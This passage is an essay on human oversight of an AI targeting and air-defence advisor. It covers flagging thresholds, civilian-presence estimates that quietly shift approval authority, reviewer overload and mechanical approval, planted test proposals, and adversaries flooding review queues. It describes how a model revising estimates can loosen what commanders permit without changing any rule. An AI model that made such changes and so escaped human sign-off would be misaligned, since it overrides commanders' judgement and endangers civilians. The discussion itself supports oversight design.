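Suppose an advisor flags a person as a possible target when it estimates at least a 95 per cent probability that the person is a fighter. At this threshold it flags 100 people in a month, and a later investigation establishes that 4 were civilians. With a threshold of 90 per cent it would have flagged 140, including 10 civilians. These data show that the lower threshold would have found 34 more fighters and wrongly flagged 6 more civilians, but they can't show whether that tradeoff is acceptable.

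A little algebra makes it clear what is missing. Let p be the probability that someone is a fighter, B the benefit of flagging a fighter and H the harm of flagging a civilian. If nothing else mattered, flagging would be worthwhile when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × H, or

p > H/(H + B).

A threshold of 0.95 treats the harm of wrongly flagging a civilian as 19 times the benefit, and a threshold of 0.90 treats it as 9 times. Field reports can improve the estimate of p for each person, but they don't measure this ratio. A model that lowered the threshold to 0.90 would therefore replace its commanders' judgment of the harm with one less than half as large, relative to the benefit. A developer could infer the ratio from officers' past decisions, but would learn only what tired officers did, which may be what the limit was supposed to prevent.

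The law doesn't leave the ratio entirely to commanders either. Additional Protocol I requires the states that have joined it to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, however useful an attack might be.

Data collected under a restriction tend to show its harm much more clearly than its benefits. This makes it difficult to judge rules of engagement, the orders that set out when forces may fire, from field data. Suppose officers at the air base must see an aircraft before they fire at it, and records show that in 30 of the last 40 night raids, drones arrived before anyone could see them. The advisor should report this, because it is a strong argument for reconsidering the rule. But the headquarters may have issued the rule to protect airliners on a nearby route. The records include the 30 raids in which the rule did harm but wouldn't include any airliner it saved, because nobody records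 an aircraft that the base didn't shoot down by mistake.

An army could reasonably allow one exception. If an alarm suggests that the advisor's estimates have become unreliable, the software could stop flagging people until someone investigates. This leaves the threshold unchanged, but it may let an attacker go unnoticed, so the staff need to know at once that the flags have stopped.

### When a fact changes what is permitted

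One objection to separating facts from limits is that the limits can depend on the facts. The law of war prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The expected harm depends on an estimate of how many civilians are likely to be there. If a model may revise that estimate, it can change what its users are allowed to do without changing any rule.

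Suppose a division requires its own approval for any strike with more than one expected civilian death and lets a brigade approve the rest. The advisor estimates a 30 per cent chance that a family of five is at home in a certain house. If a strike would kill everyone inside, the expected number of deaths is 0.3 × 5 = 1.5, so the case goes to the division. Over several weeks, night surveillance by drones shows few people around such houses, and the advisor lowers its estimate to 10 per cent. The expected number is now 0.5, and the brigade can approve the strike alone. The families may have left the district, or they may have moved into their cellars, where the drones can't see them.

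This objection is right, so a scheme should sort settings by what they affect as well as by whether they look factual. Before the advisor adopted a new estimate, the software would apply the written limits using that estimate and check whether any case would get a more permissive answer. The house would get one, so a person would have to accept the new estimate first. If the estimate had instead risen from 10 to 30 per cent, the stricter answer could take effect immediately.

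Small changes can add up, as they do across successive versions of a network, so each new estimate has to be compared with the last one a person accepted, not with yesterday's. If the estimate fell by two points a week, the case would pass from the division to the brigade after five weeks.

Even this check works only on limits that someone has written into the software, and a language model that drafts a paragraph about a house may mix its estimate and its judgement in the same sentence. Some choices are also hidden in the data's categories. Stadelmann and colleagues imagine a system that gives a site a high score as a target because it resembles hostile sites in earlier wars, although the site has recently become part of a civilian supply network. Which activities make a place a lawful target is partly a legal question, but in a training set the answer looks like any other label. An army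 would have to review the definitions behind its labels as carefully as its thresholds, and check them again when the way people live in the area changes.

### Proposals and signatures

For many assumptions that fall between fuel rates and rules of engagement, the natural compromise is for the advisor to propose a revision and a named person to accept or refuse it. A staff works with its commander in the same way, and the process leaves a record of who decided.

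The quality of the decision depends on what the proposal contains. An air-defence officer asked to lower the hit probability from 0.80 to 0.57 needs to know that the new figure rests on 20 engagements with 9 hits. The officer also needs to know that the advice would change from two interceptors per drone to three, so the stock would last under seven nights instead of ten. The proposal should include the evidence against the change, such as four misses that were all reported by one observer. It should also let the officer open the original reports, because someone who sees only the evidence the software selected can't check the change for themselves. Stadelmann and colleagues insist that whoever verifies a model's results must be able to do so independently.

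Suppose one officer reviews proposals from 30 bases. At ten minutes each, the officer can review 48 in an eight-hour shift. If 60 arrive every day, 84 will be waiting by the end of the week. The officer could keep up by spending eight minutes on each, which might be acceptable, but 300 a day would leave only 96 seconds for each. Stadelmann and colleagues cite psychological research which found that people without a meaningful role in such work get bored and slip into "mere mechanical approval". They also calculate that a system which inspects an object in 30 separate images, with 95 per cent accuracy on each, has a 78.5 per cent chance of making at least one mistake. If 95 per cent of the advisor's proposals are sound, an officer who approves 30 without checking them has the same chance of accepting at least one bad proposal.

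Adding reviewers is expensive, so it makes sense to send the existing ones fewer proposals. Most nightly changes to a hit probability don't alter the recommended number of interceptors. The software could apply those that fall within the agreed range and list them for a weekly check. If that removed 50 of the 60 daily proposals, the officer would have 48 minutes for each of the remaining ten. When six bases meet the same new drone, the software could combine their reports into one proposal with six times the evidence, but wrongly accepting it would affect all six bases.

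Armies can test whether the review still works by planting a few proposals they know to be wrong, then withdrawing the accepted ones before they take effect. If the officer accepts most of them, the officer's approval is weak evidence that a revision is sound. A modest form of co-learning might help, in which the officer later hears which accepted revisions turned out well. This gives the officer a reason to keep reading proposals and helps the officer get better at reviewing them.

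Proposals that nobody has read also need a default. If they all take effect after 24 hours, an overloaded office will have a model that keeps learning without supervision, and if they all lapse, the model will stop updating. The default should therefore depend on how much harm a wrong change could do. A proposal to add a third interceptor could take effect after a few hours, while a proposal to remove one, or to lower an estimate of civilian presence, should lapse. An enemy who knew about the queue could fill it by staging dozens of odd but harmless events just before introducing a new weapon, so the officer should see proposals in order of how much they would change rather than when they arrived.
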